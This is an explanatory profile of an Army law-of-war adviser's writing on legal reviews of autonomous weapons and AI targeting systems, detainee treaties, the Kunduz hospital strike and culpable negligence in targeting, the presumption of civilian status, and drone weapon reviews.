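In its 2017 paper, the United States said that autonomy did not by itself make a weapon illegal. A review normally leaves most questions about targeting to the commander, because the answers depend on the facts of a particular attack. But the United States noted that the designers of an autonomous weapon may program some of its responses in advance. The three tests would stay the same, but lawyers and engineers could consider some of the targeting questions during development, including how to reduce the risk to civilians.

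The paper also rejected the idea that an autonomous weapon must itself be able to make legal judgments. People must comply with the law, and they must not use a weapon they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. Realistic testing helps them know what to expect.

#### Updates in hours

In 2025, two Army lawyers, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, asked what happens when the enemy changes tactics faster than the lawyers can work. Their Lieber Institute article, *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, describes an exercise in which the enemy put tires on its tanks. The sensors on autonomous weapons no longer recognized the tanks as targets, so the software needed an update. They argued that troops in a real war might need such updates within hours.

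Under Army policy, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion. The National Security Law Division, an office under the Judge Advocate General, must then review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough called this centralized process a "single point of failure" that could not keep up with battlefield innovation.

They suggested three changes. Lawyers in individual units could do preliminary reviews and send them up the chain for final approval. Headquarters could approve a basic system and let the legal staff of a regional command review later modifications. The central office could also set up a faster review board and use AI to help sort the requests. These changes would affect who answers the three legal questions and how quickly, but not the questions themselves.

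Buchan agrees that a commander with a legal adviser can review a weapon, but he doubts that the two would always have the technical knowledge to assess a complicated AI system, or access to people who have it. The second proposal seems the safest of the three because the specialists would already have examined the basic system. It would still need a clear rule about which updates the regional staff could approve.

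That rule is hard to write. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, and rejects reviewing AI weapons continuously. Changing software that defends a country's own networks so that it can attack the enemy's would count as material, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. The tire update falls somewhere in between, because the weapon has the same purpose but might now mistake a truck carrying tires for a tank. McKee and Colclough also asked the Army to decide when retraining a system on new enemy tactics requires another review.

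#### Tests that may not predict behavior

Even without updates, good test results may be weaker evidence for an AI system than for a missile. Buchan points out that developers cannot always explain why an AI system behaves as it does. The system may have learned from incomplete or biased data, or it may keep learning after testing ends. An enemy could also trick it, for example by changing a school bus's appearance so that the system classifies it as a military vehicle.

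He would put the burden on the technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions, such as allowing its use only for defense, in stable surroundings or under direct human control. If those conditions would not work, the weapon should not be fielded.

Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that identifies people accurately at low speed in good weather but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist based on those results. Meier's method already allows advice about use, which he says "may be appropriate" after the three questions, but Buchan makes it a central part of the review for AI weapons.

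#### AI that helps choose targets

Some military AI does not need a legal review. In his 2022 post, written while he still held the Army job, Meier described three systems from an Army exercise. TITAN turned data from satellites and other sensors into targeting information, Prometheus helped identify targets, and FIRESTORM matched them with available weapons. Together they cut the time between receiving the data and selecting a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A commander still made the final choice, so none of the three counted as a weapon or needed a legal review under American policy.

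Buchan would review such systems under Article 36. He argues that Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to identify people and buildings as possible targets in Gaza, are "means" of warfare because they directly affect an army's ability to attack, even though people make the final decisions. American policy covers weapons and weapon systems but has no general requirement to review other means of warfare.

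Meier asked whether the United States should extend its reviews to AI that informs targeting decisions, but said this might be unworkable or too burdensome. He mainly argued that the legal review was the wrong place to enforce the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. He wrote that lawyers are not ethicists and that a review near the end of development comes too late. He wanted everyone involved in buying and building these systems to share the responsibility, with guidance from a team of senior officials, technologists, lawyers and ethicists.

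## What has he taught and written?

Meier teaches at Georgetown and spent a year at Emory, where he ran a law clinic. He followed his 2016 Temple article on lethal autonomous weapons with a chapter on the subject in the 2018 book *Complex Battlespaces*, but he has written more about prisoners, targeting and occupation. His most substantial article is about when a soldier who attacks the wrong target has committed a crime.

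### Georgetown, Emory and Geneva

Meier teaches part-time as an adjunct professor at Georgetown University Law Center. His biographies give no starting date, but Georgetown's outdated page suggests that he began before he left the Army job.

Meier was a visiting professor of practice at Emory University School of Law in the 2023–2024 academic year, according to Articles of War. He was also acting director of its International Humanitarian Law Clinic. Law school clinics give students supervised legal work on real problems.

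The Geneva Centre for Security Policy doesn't say when he became an associate fellow. He had some contact with it while still in government, since his 2022 post on AI and weapons reviews discussed a subject from one of its workshops.

### A treaty on prisoners

In September 2007, when he was a colonel at Fort Carson, Meier published "A Treaty We Can Live With" in The Army Lawyer. The "Protocol II" in its subtitle is the 1977 Additional Protocol II to the Geneva Conventions, which covers civil wars and some other conflicts that are not between states. The CCW protocol on mines and booby traps is also called Protocol II.

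The previous year's *Hamdan* ruling had left open what humane treatment under Common Article 3 meant in practice. Four justices had looked to Additional Protocol I for details. Meier thought this was a problem because the United States had rejected that protocol and its rules were for wars between states.

He thought Protocol II was a better fit, since its drafters had meant it to expand Common Article 3. The protocol bans torture, hostage-taking and humiliating treatment. Prisoners must receive food and medical care, and be free to practice their religion and send letters. Defendants have the right to be present at their trials and cannot be forced to testify against themselves.

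The protocol applies only if an armed group controls enough territory to carry out sustained military operations, which would exclude al-Qaeda. But the United States had always thought this limit too narrow. Presidents Reagan and Clinton had both asked the Senate to approve the treaty on the understanding that the United States would apply it to every conflict covered by Common Article 3. Meier argued that the same understanding would now extend the protocol to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

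He recommended that the Bush administration immediately apply the protocol to all detainees, get the Senate's approval, and then ask other countries to remove the limit. He also drafted the new wording. He said this would require almost no change in how the military treated prisoners, because a 2006 Pentagon directive already met or exceeded the protocol's standards. The benefit would be credibility with allies, who gave an American directive less weight than a treaty.

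If he was right, detainees would have gained little immediately beyond a standard that a later defense secretary could not simply rewrite. But his account of conditions at Guantánamo, including plans for soccer and ping-pong, relied on a State Department cable of talking points. The cable is good evidence of what the government was telling other countries, but it is weak evidence of how prisoners were treated.

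Meier wrote the article for his master's degree at the Army War College. He was blunt for a serving colonel, writing that the administration had consistently resisted giving al-Qaeda prisoners even the baseline protections of the Geneva Conventions. He thought Senate approval of the treaty was "particularly feasible" with the Democrats taking control of Congress, but the Senate has still not approved it.

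### When a mistaken attack is a crime

In the early hours of October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired more than 200 rounds at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). US investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later counted 42.

The crew had been looking for a building held by the Taliban, but the coordinates they received led to an open field. They searched for a building that matched a description from Afghan troops and chose the hospital, about 400 meters from the correct building. One crew member noticed that the correct building also fit the description, but after several attempts to clear this up, the crew went back to targeting the hospital. MSF contacted American officials about eleven minutes after the firing began, and the firing stopped roughly nineteen minutes later.

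MSF called the attack a "grave violation" of international humanitarian law. The military investigators blamed human error and failures of equipment and procedure. They found that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but did not find that anyone had committed a war crime. Sixteen service members received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges.

Meier and Hill (2018) complained in *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice* that the investigators had cited no authority for separating human error from a violation. The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal code for American service members. The article also explains how Army lawyers can use the "targeting supplement" that the Judge Advocate General issued in May 2017 to help them investigate such cases. James Hill was an Army lawyer in Korea, and Meier was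 then the Judge Advocate General's adviser on the law of war. Although they wrote in a personal capacity, the article is an insider's explanation rather than an independent assessment.

#### Mistakes and duties

They started with the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general in the Second World War. Rendulic destroyed villages, roads and ports across Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he wrongly believed that Russian forces were pursuing him. A Nuremberg tribunal found that he "may have erred in the exercise of his judgement" but was not guilty of a crime, because the facts as he saw them could have justified the decision.

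Most decisions about targets also leave room for judgment. The supplement lists six duties and pairs each with a duty to take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts.

| Targeting duty | What the person must try to find out |
|---|---|
| Attack only lawful targets | Whether this person or object is one |
| Spare hospitals and other specially protected places unless the enemy misuses them, and then warn first, except in self-defense | Whether the place has lost its protection, and how to give the warning |
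| Warn civilians before an attack that may harm them, if circumstances permit | Whether a warning is possible, and how to give it |
| Take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm | Which precautions are feasible |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Whether it would be excessive |
| Prevent subordinates from unlawfully harming protected people and property | Whether subordinates are obeying the law |

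Anyone who deliberately breaks one of these duties violates the law of armed conflict. An honest mistake is a violation only if it amounts to plain incompetence or an abuse of discretion, and the person was also culpably negligent. Culpable negligence is more than ordinary carelessness, because the person must have disregarded foreseeable harm to others. Investigators must judge the decision by how things looked at the time.

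The duties also depend on a person's authority. Someone in charge of the operation would normally have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because a junior soldier may not know why a target matters.

Meier and Hill expected prosecutions to be extremely rare under this standard. They drew on Supreme Court cases about qualified immunity, which protects police officers and other officials from many civil lawsuits, and argued that the same "breathing room" should apply to targeting. Their approach is generous to the attacker, and a foreign or international court would not have to accept it.

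#### From a violation to a charge

The military code does not specifically address unlawful targeting, so a prosecutor would have to charge ordinary crimes such as murder, involuntary manslaughter or assault. A soldier who kills an enemy in battle is not guilty of murder, because the law treats the killing as a justified part of the soldier's duty. Meier and Hill argued that this justification covers only acts that comply with the law of armed conflict. A soldier who violates a targeting duty, deliberately or through culpable negligence, loses that justification and can be tried for the killing.

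They found support in a 2010 Justice Department memorandum about a planned drone strike on Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen in Yemen. Federal law makes it a crime to kill an American abroad, but the department concluded that this law did not cover the strike, because the strike would be a lawful act of war.

Their best criticism of the Kunduz investigation was that the investigators never settled whether a crew member or commander had a legal duty to check the no-strike list by hand. The list identifies places that forces must not attack. The hospital was on it, but nobody had loaded the list into the gunship's computer.

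That omission matters because someone who neglects such a duty may not be able to plead ignorance. The tribunal that tried Rendulic also held in that judgment that a general could not use his failure to read his own reports as a defense. By the same reasoning, not knowing that the building was a hospital would not excuse a soldier who was supposed to check the list. An ordinary American procedure could create the duty to check, even if no international rule required it.

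Yet the two authors also said that a prosecution over Kunduz would probably have failed because the error was unintentional. That was too confident, because nobody could rule out culpable negligence until someone established who should have checked the list.

Meier and Hill also corrected US Central Command, which had said that only intentional acts were war crimes. The Geneva Conventions class certain serious violations as "grave breaches", which, on the supplement's reading, can include extensive damage to protected property through an especially reckless form of negligence. But this rule did not apply in Afghanistan, because the conflict there was not between states. Only willful harm to protected people could have been a grave breach there, and the investigators had found no evidence of that. Central Command was largely right about Kunduz, although its general statement of the law was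 wrong. The rule on recklessness matters more for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, in which UN investigators accused American forces of acting recklessly.

### Who explains the law

The supplement was partly meant to help the Army explain itself to allies, aid groups and the American public. In *Hays Parks on the Means and Methods of Warfare* (Articles of War, 2021), Meier and Colonel Joshua Berry urged military lawyers to do more of this by publishing. They wanted lawyers to describe the law as it is, rather than as some people would like it to be.

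Their model was Parks, who had held the Army's law-of-war post. He thought that lawyers needed to understand how weapons work, down to the weight and speed of a bullet. Because one type of sniper bullet had a small opening at the tip, some Army lawyers in Iraq had believed it was an illegal "hollow-point", which is designed to expand in the body. Parks explained that the opening was there to improve accuracy at long range.

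The Army Lawyer published many of Parks's weapons reviews, and Meier and Berry praised them as examples to follow. This complicates Meier's later defense of keeping reviews secret. A review of a rifle bullet may reveal less than a review of a new missile, but Parks showed that the Army can publish at least some reviews.

Government lawyers can also be wrong about what the law is. The Defense Department's law-of-war manual used to say that customary law contained no presumption that a person or object was civilian. Many experts called this a mistake. In July 2023 the department changed the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

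Meier welcomed the revision in Articles of War's *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023) and called the old wording a misstatement of international law. He was still the Army's adviser and belonged to the working group that took part in the revision, so he was hardly a neutral judge of it. A critic had said that a new presumption would only cause confusion. Meier replied that it was not new, because commanders had always needed information that a target was military before they could attack it. The law professor Adil Haque saw the history differently. According to Articles of War's *Redefining Doubt*, he thought the rule might not have been part of customary law in the past but was now widely accepted.

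As with Protocol II, Meier argued that American forces already did what the rule required and that the government should say so. If they did, the new wording would change few attacks. He still thought it could further reduce accidental harm to civilians. That might happen if some commanders had taken the old wording literally, but he gave no examples.

### Drones and weapons reviews

By 2025 Meier wanted to change the weapons review system he had once helped to run. In July the Pentagon had ordered the armed services to buy large numbers of cheap drones and cut bureaucracy. Ukraine had used more than 300 drone models, and its soldiers were attaching grenades, anti-tank weapons and parts of cluster munitions to them. A central office could hardly review every combination of drone and weapon before troops used it.

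In *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (Articles of War, 2025), Meier said that judge advocates closer to the front should do these reviews, with specialists in Washington helping to keep the results consistent. If soldiers significantly changed a weapon, the reviewer should consider whether it needed another review. McKee and Colclough had suggested something similar for autonomous weapons.

He described this as a way to make reviews help innovation rather than hinder it. But he did not say what counts as a significant change, or explain how a lawyer in the field would get the test data that a review needs. Fitting a new explosive to a drone could raise all three of his legal questions again. A unit in combat would have little time to study the wounds the explosive causes, and its lawyer might be under pressure to approve it.

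### Occupation and the textbook

Meier has often written about occupation, when a foreign army controls territory. His posts include *The Question of Whether Gaza Is Occupied Territory* (2023) and *Is Ukraine Occupying Territory in Russia?* (2024), which he published 20 days after Ukrainian forces entered the Kursk region. He has also written for law journals at Southwestern and Georgetown. Geoffrey Corn's curriculum vitae lists a book chapter he wrote with Meier about giving commanders better information to reduce the risk to civilians.

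Meier's most recent book is the third edition of *The Law of Armed Conflict: An Operational Approach*, a textbook that came out in July 2026. Corn and Hansen wrote the second edition with Richard Jackson, Christopher Jenks, Eric Jensen and James Schoettler, but without Meier. Jackson, Jensen and Schoettler had all written for the same 2007 issue of *The Army Lawyer* as Meier.

According to Aspen Publishing, the third edition of *The Law of Armed Conflict* has one new author, the third on the book to have been the Army's senior expert on the subject. The new author is almost certainly Meier. All the authors are retired Army officers. The book mainly presents the American interpretation of the law, but also covers disagreements with allies, academics and humanitarian groups. Each chapter has a wartime scenario and problems in which the student acts as a military lawyer advising a commander.

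The new edition draws on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and has more on neutrality and emerging technology. None of its 16 chapter titles mentions autonomous weapons. The most likely place for them is the chapter on the means of warfare, which covers the rules on weapons.
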